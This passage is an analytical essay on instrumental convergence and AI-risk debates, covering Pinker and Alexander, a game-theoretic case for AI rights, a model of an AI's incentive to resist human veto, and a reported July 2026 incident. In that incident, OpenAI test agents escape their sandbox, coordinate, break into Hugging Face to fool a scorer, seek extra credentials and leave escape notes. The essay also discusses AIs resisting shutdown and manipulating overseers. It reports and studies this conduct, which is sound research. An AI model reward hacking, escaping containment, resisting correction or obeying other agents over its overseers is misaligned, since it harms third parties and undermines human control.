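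Zador and LeCun wrote that AI "almost certainly will" become a weapon and might lead to new kinds of warfare. They also listed failures in life-critical uses, mass job losses, rising inequality and unforeseen dangers, and they considered all of these more worrying than an accidental takeover. At worst, they wrote, armies of superintelligent robots might fight a third world war under human command. Such a war could be an existential catastrophe, and it would involve superintelligence but not instrumental convergence, because people would supply the goals.

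Bengio tried to bring this kind of danger back into the discussion. He wrote that even if developers learned to prevent rogue AI, a person greedy for power might deliberately release dangerous systems, and that "we don't even need superintelligent AIs, to feel very concerned". The others said little about this. LeCun remarked that society's occasional failure to control corporations and governments is a more immediate existential threat than AI, but he treated the two threats as separate. Bengio's point was that AI could give such organisations much more power.

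Zador called the focus on killer robots a distraction from more serious issues. He then suggested that killer robots might be "a metaphor (or metonym) for the set of all scary scenarios". If people use the phrase that way, an argument against killer robots will sound like an argument against every scary scenario, including the dangers in Zador's own article.

LeCun went furthest, writing that existential threats to humanity "have to be explicitly designed as such". That claim covers every route to disaster, so it wouldn't follow even if instrumental convergence were false. Russell offered climate change as a counterexample. Many people regard it as an existential or near-existential threat, yet nobody designed it, and the fossil-fuel companies that contributed to it were pursuing profit.

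### Pinker and Alexander

The psychologist Steven Pinker had made a similar argument a year earlier in Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, an extract from his book *Enlightenment Now*. He argued that fear of a robot uprising confuses intelligence with motivation. Jet planes fly better than eagles, he wrote, but nobody worries that they will swoop down and seize our cattle. He also thought the fear treats intelligence as a magic potion that can solve any problem. Pinker then considered machines that carry out badly worded instructions to the letter. He thought these scenarios refuted themselves, because a machine smart enough to rewire brains could work out what people meant.

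Without these fantasies, Pinker concluded, AI "is like any other technology", which people develop gradually, test before use and keep adjusting for safety. Here he goes from rejecting one danger to offering reassurance about the others. But whether an AI system would want to conquer anyone has no bearing on whether companies will test it properly, or on what a government might do with it. Pinker knew that people could be the problem, and in his answer to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), he imagined a malevolent human who designs and releases a battalion of robots.

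Pinker returned to the subject in September 2026, after the blogger Scott Alexander challenged him to a public debate. Alexander is a co-author of AI 2027, a forecast published in April 2025. In one of its two endings, a superintelligent AI waits until people trust it, covers the land with factories and solar panels, and then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. This ending illustrates instrumental convergence, since the AI kills people only because they obstruct its plans.

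Pinker declined the debate in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026). He granted in the subtitle that the dangers of AI "are real", but he still considered most of the doomers' scenarios preposterous, including the one in which AI turns our bodies into paperclips. He also argued that intelligence isn't a single quantity that can grow without limit. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment.

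Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replied that he needs only the common-sense premise that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that at some point they will surpass people. He reminded Pinker of a 2022 discussion about why GPT-3 couldn't add one trophy to two. Pinker had doubted that larger models would overcome such failures. GPT-4 could do the sum, and an OpenAI model slightly more advanced than GPT-6 has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

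Alexander is more convincing in this exchange, because the progress he describes happened. But that progress is evidence about how capable AI will become, which is a separate question from what it will do. A reader could accept everything Alexander says about GPT-6 but agree with Pinker about paperclips and doubt that a superintelligence would want to remove humanity. That reader could still worry a great deal about what people will do with such a capable system.

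Pinker's second reply, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), opens with the AI 2027 ending and Alexander's estimates of a one-in-five to one-in-three chance that AI will drive humanity extinct. Its subtitle distinguishes AI safety from AI doom, a distinction his 2018 article had blurred. By then the two men may have been closer than their tone suggested. In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire in the novelist's voice, Hollis Robbins (2026) observes that both think AI is dangerous and want regulation, and that they disagree only about the nature of the machine. Yet when Michael Shermer (2026) interviewed Pinker that week in *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*, the first question in the episode's description was whether greater intelligence brings a desire for power, the same question Zador and LeCun had started from seven years before.

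### What a refutation removes

Refuting one argument for a conclusion doesn't refute the conclusion. If instrumental convergence turned out to be false, any argument for AI risk that doesn't rely on it would be unaffected.

Still, a buyer who was worried mainly about woodworm should now be much less worried, so it would be just as wrong to say that nothing had changed. How much a refutation should reduce worry depends on how much of the risk came from the route it rules out. Some invented numbers illustrate this.

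Suppose you put the risk of a catastrophe from AI at 10 percent. Seven of those ten percentage points come from machines seeking power, and the other three come from everything else. You then read an argument that persuades you to cut the power-seeking part by 90 percent. If the routes don't overlap, the calculation is:

remaining risk = 3 + (7 × 0.1) = 3.7 percentage points

A colleague starts at 5 percent, with two points from power-seeking and three from everything else. The same argument cuts the power-seeking risk by 90 percent, which leaves your colleague at 3 + (2 × 0.1) = 3.2 percent. You started at 10 percent and are now at 3.7, close to your colleague, because you both assign three points to the other dangers. Someone whose 10 points all came from power-seeking would be left with one.

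You therefore cannot tell from a single total, such as Alexander's, how much a successful attack on convergence should change it. The size of the cut is also disputable. The critics have shown only that the strong convergence claim lacks a proof, so a 90 percent cut may be too large. A 50 percent cut would leave 6.5 points.

The 3.7 figure also assumes that the routes don't overlap. Suppose a terrorist releases an AI system that then starts gathering power for itself. If you had counted this under "everything else", part of your three points would also depend on machines seeking power, and 3.7 would be too high. Evidence against convergence can therefore lower the estimates for other routes, but only to the extent that those routes rely on machines seeking power.

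### Why people run the two together

Part of the explanation is historical. Omohundro presented his argument in 2008 and Bostrom published his in 2012, years before anyone could talk to a large language model. Nobody knew how advanced AI would work, who would own it or what people would use it for, so it was hard to describe a specific danger. Bostrom recommended convergence for cases like this, where we know almost nothing about an agent's goals. People could still make an argument about agents with arbitrary goals, and it became the standard case for AI risk.

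Sceptics still define themselves against Bostrom's case for AI risk. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) cite his paper as an example of the outlook they reject, which treats AI as something like a separate species. They add that calling AI normal doesn't understate its impact, since electricity and the internet were normal technologies too. They reject the picture of a superintelligent rival but still expect AI to transform society, though a reader who knows only Bostrom's version of the risk could easily take their title as reassurance.

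Loose use of the word "existential" adds to the confusion. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, find it on both sides of the debate. Bengio has used "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably. Joy Buolamwini, a critic of the focus on existential risk, moves between lethal weapons, individual deaths and structural violence without clearly separating them.

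In the strict sense, a risk is existential only if the harm would be permanent as well as terrible. Instrumental convergence seemed to meet that high standard easily, whereas it takes more work to explain why people could never recover from an accident or an attack. Other dangers therefore tended to be labelled "near-term" or "mundane", even when they involved mass death.

Swoboda and colleagues propose that "existential risk" should mean primarily the risk of extinction. That would make debates clearer, but a definition limited to extinction would draw attention away from dystopias that humanity could never escape, which the philosopher Toby Ord also counts as existential risks. People might build such a dystopia with AI systems that obey them perfectly.

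Swoboda and colleagues also describe two main pathways to extinction in the literature. One is through accidents and misuse, and the other, which gets more attention, is through AI systems with misaligned goals. In their reconstruction, the misalignment pathway relies on convergence and superintelligence, neither of which the accident and misuse pathway requires.

Sceptics tend to attack the most famous premise. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) recalls doing so in a three-hour conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI in January 2025. His main argument was that an AI could want to kill us only if it had wants. He now thinks his objections were the kind that come to mind first and already have well-known replies. He also discusses a paper by Andrew Critch and Jacob Tsimerman that classifies the ways AI might kill everyone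 and gives an example of each class. Doubts about whether machines have wants can't rule out a scenario in which a person wants to kill everyone and uses AI to do it.

Advocates encourage the confusion when they answer a question about a particular system with the general argument. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton had described an experiment in which a chatbot learned that its company was about to shut it down. He concluded that such systems want to survive as we do. Quanta Magazine's *Why do we tell ourselves scary stories about AI* (2026) adds that the chatbot had instructions to promote renewable energy at all costs, and that a company email explained how it could copy itself to another server. When the magazine's writer asked Hinton whether the chatbot, Claude, really had a survival instinct, he replied that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to form subgoals would see the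 need for self-preservation. That may be true of intelligent agents in general, but it doesn't show why this chatbot behaved as it did.

Similarly, when a sceptic asks how a lesser failure could end civilisation, an advocate who shares Carlsmith's doubts about other routes to catastrophe will answer by describing an AI takeover. The answer is reasonable, but the sceptic may conclude that lesser failures matter only if they lead to a takeover.

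People also treat the dangers as competing for attention. Zador's complaint about distraction has become one of the most common objections to work on existential risk, and Swoboda and colleagues examine it in detail. One version holds that talk of extinction feeds hype and draws investment into AI. They find no evidence of this and suggest that the causation may run the other way, with ChatGPT attracting the investment and the faster development that followed making more people worry about extinction. Even if the complaint were correct, it would not be evidence about how likely extinction is. But once people see two camps, anyone who doubts a machine takeover seems to belong with those who think the long-term worries are overblown.

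Some sceptics avoid this by drawing attention to another danger when they reject the first. In September 2026, a researcher's resignation from Anthropic set off a wave of warnings about extinction. Writing about these warnings in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, the journalist Carl Franzen (2026) says that he worries less about AI killing humanity than about some people using AI "to oppress, hurt and kill their fellow humans".

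### For some advocates it is the crux

Sceptics who concentrate on convergence are sometimes attacking an argument that people actually make. MIRI's case rests on the claim that superintelligent systems pursuing the wrong goals would be lethally dangerous. If wrong goals didn't tend to bring a superintelligence into conflict with people, little of that case would remain, except perhaps the argument that most successful plans for very hard tasks are dangerous.

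Some advocates say that their view depends on the claim. One calls it a huge crux and describes two discoveries that would make them much more optimistic: that convergent behaviour won't appear for another 15 years, and that systems prone to it will always be less useful, economically and militarily, than systems that aren't. Other participants in these discussions have the impression that belief in convergence and worry about AI are closely linked, and that the usual case for AI risk would have to look quite different without convergence.

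Other advocates disagree. They point out that viruses kill large numbers of people without having goals or plans, so a thing can be dangerous without converging on any instrumental goals. They see convergence more as a consequence of a simpler belief about what the most capable and general systems will be like than as a foundation of the case for AI risk.

How much rejecting convergence weakens the case for AI risk depends on the reason for rejecting it. If someone showed that very capable AI systems don't consistently pursue long-term goals, that would undermine convergence, but it would also weaken other arguments that depend on such goals. An objection like Thorstad's, which concerns how far systems would go to achieve their goals rather than whether they have any, has a narrower effect.

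### Weaker argument, weaker grounds for policy?

Thorstad draws implications for AI governance from his criticism of the power-seeking argument. If that argument is weak, any policy whose only purpose is to prevent an AI takeover has weaker grounds. We can see which policies this applies to by looking at the harms that lawmakers and regulators have named.

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. Its safety chapter names four risks that developers of the most advanced models must always assess.

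| Harm | SB 1047 | SB 53 | EU code | If convergence is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Stays |
| Cyberattacks | On critical infrastructure | By a model without meaningful human oversight | Yes | Stays |
| Acts by a poorly supervised model that would be crimes if a person did them | Yes | Murder, assault, extortion and theft | Not a separate item | Mostly stays |
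| Loss of control over a model | Not a separate item | A model evading its developer or user | Yes | Stays, with less support |
| Large-scale manipulation of people | Not a separate item | Not a separate item | Yes | Stays |

Even if instrumental convergence were false, people could still use an AI system that does as they ask to develop weapons, carry out cyberattacks and manipulate others. Most of the risk of crime-like acts by a poorly supervised model would also remain. Such a model could do great damage because someone told it to, because it misunderstood its task, or because it was reward hacking.

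Loss of control is the risk that depends most on instrumental convergence. The EU code lists power-seeking as one possible source of it, along with deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in a model's goals. A model might do any of these because of how its developers trained it, even if most possible goals gave it no reason to. Without the convergence argument, regulators would lose one reason to expect such behaviour in advance and would have to rely more on tests and incidents.

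The thresholds in these laws are also far below an existential catastrophe. SB 53 applies to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. SB 1047 set the threshold for cyberattacks and crime-like acts at mass casualties or $500 million in damage. A person can believe that an AI system could contribute to a disaster of that size without accepting the strong convergence claim.

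Thorstad's criticism matters more for drastic proposals. According to Robbins, Pinker's preferred safeguards include legal liability for harm, which makes sense whatever causes the harm. Alexander wants limits on computing power, and thinks that if alignment research falls short, the alternative is a permanent ban on minds smarter than ours. Such a ban would also prevent some misuse, but it would give up any good those minds might do, and it is much harder to justify if a takeover is unlikely.

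## A case built on rivalry between people and AI systems

One can accept much of the criticism of instrumental convergence and still expect AI to be very dangerous. The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib do so in *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They write that cracks have appeared in both classic premises, orthogonality and instrumental convergence. They worry instead that people and AI systems will compete for scarce resources, much as people compete with one another.

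### Imitators and maximizers

Goldstein and Salib doubt the classic premises because of how language models learn. A language model first learns to predict text that people wrote, so its reasoning and apparent goals tend to resemble ours, which goals drawn at random would hardly ever do. They add that the classic argument predicts that better reasoners will have a stronger tendency to maximise, or push a single goal as far as it will go. Yet language models became excellent reasoners without seeming to maximise anything. Goldstein and Salib find it hard to imagine Claude 4 or GPT-5 acting like Bostrom's paperclip maker, which recounts its paperclips until it has used up the solar system.

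They also doubt that a rational AI would always try to improve itself. An AI that builds a more capable successor has the same problem its own developers had, because it can't be sure the successor will share its goals. If so, two items on Bostrom's list, better thinking and unchanged goals, can conflict.

A chatbot fetching paperclips for a user has no means of consuming the solar system, so its restraint is weak evidence of what a more powerful system would do. Goldstein and Salib also give a reason why AI systems might come to resemble people less. Reasoning models first learn to imitate human text, but developers then train them by trial and error, rewarding long chains of reasoning that reach the right answer in subjects such as mathematics, where a computer can check it. AlphaZero, a program that mastered several board games, learned in a similar way, and its strategies can be very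 hard for people to understand. The more a model's abilities come from this kind of training, the less we can infer about its goals from the human text it started with.

The argument from rivalry is meant to hold even if AI systems remain human-like. Competition over resources leads people into conflicts ranging from petty crime to world war, so an AI with roughly human values might also fight us if it expected us to fight it.

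### Why both sides attack

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, model this rivalry as a game. They consider AI systems that have goals in conflict with ours, can anticipate others' actions, and have moderate power, meaning abilities within a wide range around human level. Such a system has some chance of escaping human control but would run a serious risk in an open fight.

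The conflict starts because present law treats an AI system as property, so any effort it spends on its own goals is a loss to its owner. If a system's goals overlap with the company's by 40 percent, the company will want to replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80 percent. The system can't achieve its goals if the company deletes or retrains it, so it has a reason to resist. If it does, the police and perhaps the army will side with the owner, and the system will then be in conflict with people who had no part in the original dispute.

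A limited attack is dangerous for whichever side makes it. An AI that killed one chief executive to avoid shutdown would face reprisals from everyone else, and people who disabled an AI only temporarily could expect it to strike back. Salib and Goldstein conclude that whoever attacks has reason to make the other side's defeat permanent. They count it as an attack when people shut down, retrain or totally control an AI. The alternative to attacking is to leave the other side alone.

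| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI attacks** | AI 1,000, people 1,000 | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **The AI leaves people alone** | AI 0, people 5,000 | AI 3,000, people 3,000 |

If people are going to attack, an AI gets a payoff of 1,000 by fighting back and nothing otherwise. If people are going to leave it alone, it gets 5,000 from a surprise attack and 3,000 from keeping the peace. The AI does better by attacking in both cases, and so do people, who face the same payoffs. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although peace would have given them 3,000 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and promising to keep the peace doesn't solve it, because each side would gain by breaking the promise.

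The result depends on the order of the payoffs, not their exact size. Salib and Goldstein assume that the winner gets resources the loser would have used, fighting destroys some of those resources, attacking is better than being attacked, and a war in which both sides attack destroys the most. They acknowledge that other assumptions would produce a different game. If peace were worth more than a successful surprise attack, for instance, neither side would want to attack an opponent it trusted. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest such game to escape. That makes it a demanding test for a remedy, but not an estimate of how likely a war is.

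The game also has only two players, a united humanity and a single AI, each with two options. *From Conflict to Coexistence*, an essay that builds on the proposal, objects that this leaves out much of the real situation. Salib and Goldstein reply that millions of copies of one system might well act as a single player if they shared the same goals and could coordinate. Humanity is harder to treat as a single player, since a company's rivals might be glad to shelter an AI that the company wanted to delete.

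### How trade could keep the peace

Threatening an AI with punishment would achieve little in this game, because the AI already expects people to destroy it. Salib and Goldstein therefore look for something to offer it, such as a right not to be deleted or treated in the worst ways. Suppose that with this right, an AI that obeys people gets 1,500 and the people who exploit it get 3,500. The AI would rather obey than fight and get 1,000, and people would rather exploit it than leave it alone and get 3,000.

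This peace is fragile. It works because an attack on a passive opponent was worth 5,000, which left enough to share. If the attack were worth only 3,999, people couldn't give the AI more than 1,000 and still keep more than 3,000. The AI's gains also come out of people's share, so it would have good reason to suspect that people would later take the right away.

Trade can make both sides better off. Salib and Goldstein propose giving capable AI systems some of the rights that companies have, namely to make contracts, own property, and sue people who harm them. An AI might invent a vaccine in return for computing time to use for its own goal. At present, the buyer could take the vaccine and refuse to provide the computing time, or the AI's owner could confiscate it. If a court would enforce the deal, both sides would have a reason to make it. But a contract not to go to war would be useless,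 because if the AI broke it by destroying humanity, no court would remain to hear the case.

In the model, each completed trade is worth 3 to each side. A successful surprise attack is worth 5,000, but it ends trade. After 1,667 trades each side has gained 5,001, so a side that keeps trading for long enough does better than one that attacks successfully.

The calculation leaves out discounting, the practice of counting later gains for less than earlier ones. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would in general only increase the number of trades required. But discounting also puts a ceiling on what trade can ever be worth. If each trade counts for δ times as much as the one before, an endless series of them is worth

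3 / (1 − δ)

which is more than 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. An AI that took more than 0.06 percent off the value of each successive trade would never prefer trading to a successful attack, however long the trading went on. The condition is easy to meet if the two sides trade thousands of times a day. It is much harder to meet if trades are rare or if the AI thinks the arrangement will soon collapse.

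Even without discounting, rights don't rule out war. An AI that expects people to attack still does better by attacking, since it gets 1,000 instead of nothing. Peace and war are both stable outcomes, and which one happens depends on what each side expects. Salib and Goldstein therefore favour granting rights before AI systems are dangerous, because sacrificing some control over a weak system would signal that people meant to cooperate.

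They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. These findings make the mechanism plausible, but none of these groups could copy itself or become far more capable within a few years.

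### Objections to AI rights

One objection is that people will soon have nothing to sell. Salib and Goldstein answer with comparative advantage, the economic principle that you can gain by hiring someone who is worse than you at a job. Alice, a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour, could prepare her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, needs an hour and charges $300. Alice should still hire Betty, because doing the return herself would cost her $500 in lost earnings.

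An AI that wanted to find prime numbers might similarly pay people to maintain its servers, so that it could spend all its computing power on primes. But this arrangement benefits the AI only if people don't use up whatever it is short of. People can live without specialised AI chips, so an AI short of chips could gain by hiring them. But because people need energy to live, an AI short of energy would do best to "let humans starve in the dark," as Salib and Goldstein put it.

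A more serious objection is that rights would make AI systems richer and therefore stronger. An AI might trade peacefully until it no longer needed or feared people, and then attack. Salib and Goldstein reply that without rights a war with a moderately powerful AI is practically certain anyway, so rights can at worst delay it, though they admit that a later war might be harder to win. This reply holds only if their payoff table is accurate. If many such systems would have accepted correction, giving them money and legal protection would strengthen systems that would not have fought anyway.

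Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights. The law could forbid AI systems from improving themselves without human oversight or buying weapons and political influence, and could require them to report how they use their computing power. Salib and Goldstein would also withhold any right to reproduce or keep secrets. As a further deterrent, they suggest a mechanism that could cripple the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency, which would hurt an AI much more than people.

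Their answers are in some tension. They respond to the worry that rights would be hard to take back by saying that people would readily override those rights after a frightening attack. That is reassuring for people, but an AI that knew this would have less reason to rely on its rights.

### The premise comes back

The argument from rivalry doesn't depend on superintelligence. In fact, the proposed rights would do nothing to restrain an AI that could defeat humanity at no risk to itself and had no use for human labour. The argument also doesn't depend on AI systems having random goals. Salib and Goldstein point out that if two AI systems were each perfectly aligned with one of two rival groups of people, they would inherit the groups' conflict.

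The argument from rivalry assumes that an AI wants resources that people also want, and that it loses something when people shut it down or retrain it. If we don't know its goals, the obvious reason to expect this is that resources and continued operation help with most goals, which is the weak convergence claim. *AI Rights for Human Safety* relies on this claim openly, warning that instrumental convergence would remain a problem even if developers could give AI systems exactly the final goals they intended. The AI Frontiers essay presents rivalry as a replacement for older premises that have weakened, but the argument still needs the weak form of one of them, instrumental convergence.

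A model trained on human writing might also get the motive by imitation, picking up a human wish to survive and to own things whether or not these would help with most other goals. The argument would then rest on evidence about what models learn from that writing. Human writing is full of affection, guilt and respect for the law, so a model that learned to want property might also learn not to kill people to get it.

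Thorstad objected that the theorem of Turner and colleagues doesn't link avoiding shutdown to trying to disempower humanity, since an agent can do the first without the second. Salib and Goldstein's game adds a way the first could lead to the second, because an AI that resists only a little invites a response it can't survive.

The payoffs in the table still depend on the AI caring very little about the people it would harm. Suppose it minds destroying humanity enough to take 1,500 off the value of any attack. If people attack, the AI now gets −500 by fighting back and 0 by giving in, so it gives in. People still do best by "attacking", which here can simply mean retraining a faulty system. They get their 5,000, and there is no war. The result is the same if the AI has no such aversion but doesn't much mind retraining, so that giving in is worth 1,100 to it, more than the 1,000 it would get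 by fighting back. The table is therefore built on much of what the strong convergence claim is supposed to establish.

### The cost of a human veto

Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, derives an AI's motive to resist control without counting goals or supposing a war. Most goals take time to achieve, and while an agent is working on one, people might stop it or change its instructions. How much of its goal the agent can expect to achieve is therefore

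X* − vL

where X* is what it would expect to achieve if nobody ever intervened, v is the probability that somebody will, and L is the expected loss if they do. With invented values of 100 for X*, 10 percent for v and 80 for L, the agent expects to achieve 92. If it could halve the probability of intervention at no cost, it would expect 96. The same reasoning applies to proving theorems or making paperclips.

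This avoids Gallow's objection to drawing conclusions from random desires. Clark concedes that Gallow found no general bias towards self-preservation, and replies that the need to keep running comes from the goal itself. But the formula doesn't measure how strong the motive is. Gallow's Sia, who wants only to bring you a quart of milk, might finish in ten minutes, and the chance of anyone stopping her in that time is so small that it's hardly worth reducing. Clark accepts that "direction without magnitude yields an incentive, not a prediction".

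The derivation also requires an agent that sees no benefit in human correction. An agent that is unsure what its goal should be, or that expects its overseers to catch its mistakes, can have good reason to keep them in charge. Clark conjectures that AI systems will by default see no such benefit, but says that current evidence doesn't settle the matter.

Clark tested whether AI models could follow the argument by giving eight of them the premises in neutral language, ten times each. Six of the eight concluded in most of their answers that the agent would have a reason to make intervention less likely or less damaging. This shows that the conclusion is easy to reach from the premises, but it isn't evidence that any of the models has that goal or would act on it.

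An agent with this incentive can do more than attack people or leave them alone. Clark considers four options: it can comply, make itself indispensable, influence its overseers, or remove them. In the example above, the agent loses 8 points on average to human intervention, so removing humanity could gain it at most 8. If people supply electricity, chips and repairs that are worth more than that to the agent, removing them would leave it worse off than complying, even if it were sure to succeed. Similarly, companies often lobby their regulators but almost never try to destroy them. Clark doesn't predict which option an AI would choose, but a moderately powerful system that still needed people might do better by influencing them than by starting the war in Salib and Goldstein's game.

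Thorstad answered the strong convergence claim by saying that an agent may care about things besides power. Clark argues that even a sincere concern for human welfare might not make an AI accept oversight. Killing everyone would defeat such an AI's purpose, but manipulating the few people who can overrule it might not. Clark puts their number at roughly 20,000, counting the staff of every leading AI company and its regulators, out of a world population of 8.1 billion. Harm to so small a group would barely count under a goal that simply added up everyone's welfare. It would count much more if the goal also gave weight to people's control over their own future. Developers would have to specify that part of the goal and then preserve it through training.

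## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI models left a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents were taking a test of hacking skills, and nobody had told them to attack anyone outside it. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* called it the first publicly known case of an autonomous system of AI agents designing and carrying out such an attack. The incident left detailed records of what some AI systems did, while the arguments of Clark, Salib and Goldstein concern what such systems would have reason to do. People disagree about whether the records support instrumental convergence.

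### From a test to a break-in

The test, called ExploitGym, gives an agent a piece of software with a known flaw, which the agent must use to retrieve a secret string of text, known as a flag. Some of the tasks are probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models.

OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it ran them without many of the safeguards that customers' versions have. It left out the filters that block dangerous hacking requests, the standing instructions that tell a model to stay within bounds, and a second model that reviews risky actions. It also didn't run the monitors that check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. The two models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public, and an unreleased research model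 of similar size, which OpenAI had trained to be very persistent. The research model did most of the damage.

Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access. But they all used the same internal service to download software, and by 8 July some had found ways to reach the internet through it and leave each other messages on it. Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, later examined about 1,300 transcripts at OpenAI's invitation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they estimated that 1,200 agents used this message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

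On 9 July, agents broke into an application that another organisation was running on the cloud service Modal, and later used it as a base. On 10 July, one agent found Hugging Face users' login credentials exposed on the public internet and shared them with the others. Agents got into Hugging Face's own servers on 11 July. OpenAI says in its longer technical report that the agents ran code on 41 of these servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Early on 12 July, many agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running, probably because an outside process ended them. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

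When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, OpenAI still didn't know that its models were responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. On 19 July, a security alert led OpenAI to agents that had taken full control of a computing cluster in its own research network. OpenAI connected the two incidents on 20 July and made its role public the next day (OpenAI, 2026). It published its full findings on 26 August, the same day as Wijk and colleagues.

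Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Early accounts said that the agents wanted to steal the test's answers. But according to the August findings, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task within hours of finding each other. They had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

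### Four patterns of misalignment

OpenAI identified four patterns behind the agents' conduct: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and a readiness to adopt goals from other agents. It found that training had encouraged several of them.

In one training task, for example, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward, which made similar behaviour more likely in future. The agents' persistence made the cheating worse, because they rarely gave up, and they tried riskier methods the longer they worked. The 198 tasks that no model had solved made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

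OpenAI thinks the unauthorised communication grew out of training that let agents delegate work to one another. The agents did not reliably distrust one another's instructions. One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because its task didn't cover real infrastructure. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued.

### Forbidden means to an assigned goal

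Many commentators concluded that the agents had simply cheated. In *The OpenAI “rogue AI” that wasn’t*, a briefing first published in July, ndurner repeats a distinction then circulating online. A system has misaligned means if it pursues its assigned goal in forbidden ways, and misaligned ends if it pursues a different goal. On this reading, the agents had only misaligned means, since they were loose for days and, as far as anyone then knew, looked only for help with a test. ndurner compares them to the boat that drove in circles to collect points.

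According to ndurner, the researcher Herbie Bradley argued that a case of reward hacking doesn't imply the much more dangerous properties associated with instrumental convergence. Bradley also noted that developers had already dealt with smaller versions of reward hacking, such as models that cheated on coding tests, and expected them to fix new versions as they appeared.

Other experts objected to how the press described the incident. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, criticised terms such as "rogue" and "loss of control" for attributing agency to a machine, when the causes were faulty incentives and a test environment with a way out. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was behaving somewhat cautiously.

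Scott Alexander accepts much of this description but isn't reassured by it. In his Astral Codex Ten post *The Hugging Face Incident*, he points out that the paperclip maximiser was also only following instructions. He expects that training AI systems to complete long tasks will give them the goals of succeeding at the current task, repeating actions that brought success before, and gaining capabilities that make them more successful in general. Omohundro and Bostrom predicted something close to the last of these, but Alexander attributes it to how companies train their models.

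Bradley is right that reward hacking can occur without any convergent behaviour, since the boat hacked its reward without acquiring anything. But even if only the agents' means were misaligned, that doesn't count against convergence, because convergence is a claim about means. Omohundro's chess robot has exactly the goal its designers gave it, and the danger comes from what it does to achieve that goal.

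The break-in alone is also too little support for Alexander's reading, because instrumental convergence is about agents with widely different goals, and all of these agents were taking the same test. The earlier training records are more useful because the tasks varied. OpenAI describes an agent that couldn't open the links in a spreadsheet task and tried to break into the shared software service to get internet access. Another had to give a social media post a particular timestamp, found no button for this, and took full control of the machine it was running on. These tasks have little in common, but both agents tried to get more access than they had been given.

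That is some evidence for the weak convergence claim, though in each case the access would have supplied something the task was missing. One could also say that both agents had the same final goal, a high score. The evidence fits both readings, which gives some support to Arepo's complaint that the idea of convergence predicts too little.

### Did the agents seek more than the task needed?

To tell the two readings apart, we would need to know whether the agents did anything that their assigned task doesn't explain. An agent that cares only about a test has no use for access that can't help with the test. An agent with a general tendency to seek power would gather such access anyway, keep it after the test and try to stop people from taking it away.

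The August reports weaken the claim that the agents sought only help with their own tasks. OpenAI writes that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began to pursue access, credentials and information that might be useful to "the collective". Wijk and colleagues looked at 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. Of these, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, but 66 also showed a broader interest in obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials. Many joined without a clear idea of how the attack would help, hoping to find something interesting.

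These numbers are rough. The investigators had too many transcripts to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to classify the motives. They didn't have time to check its classifications carefully, and they say they can't rule out that it misled them.

Some of the access also outlasted the agents that obtained it. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found keys and code left over from the earlier activity and used them to regain administrator access. When OpenAI cleaned up its systems the next day, it removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* cites a Reuters report that one agent left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to escape OpenAI's constraints.

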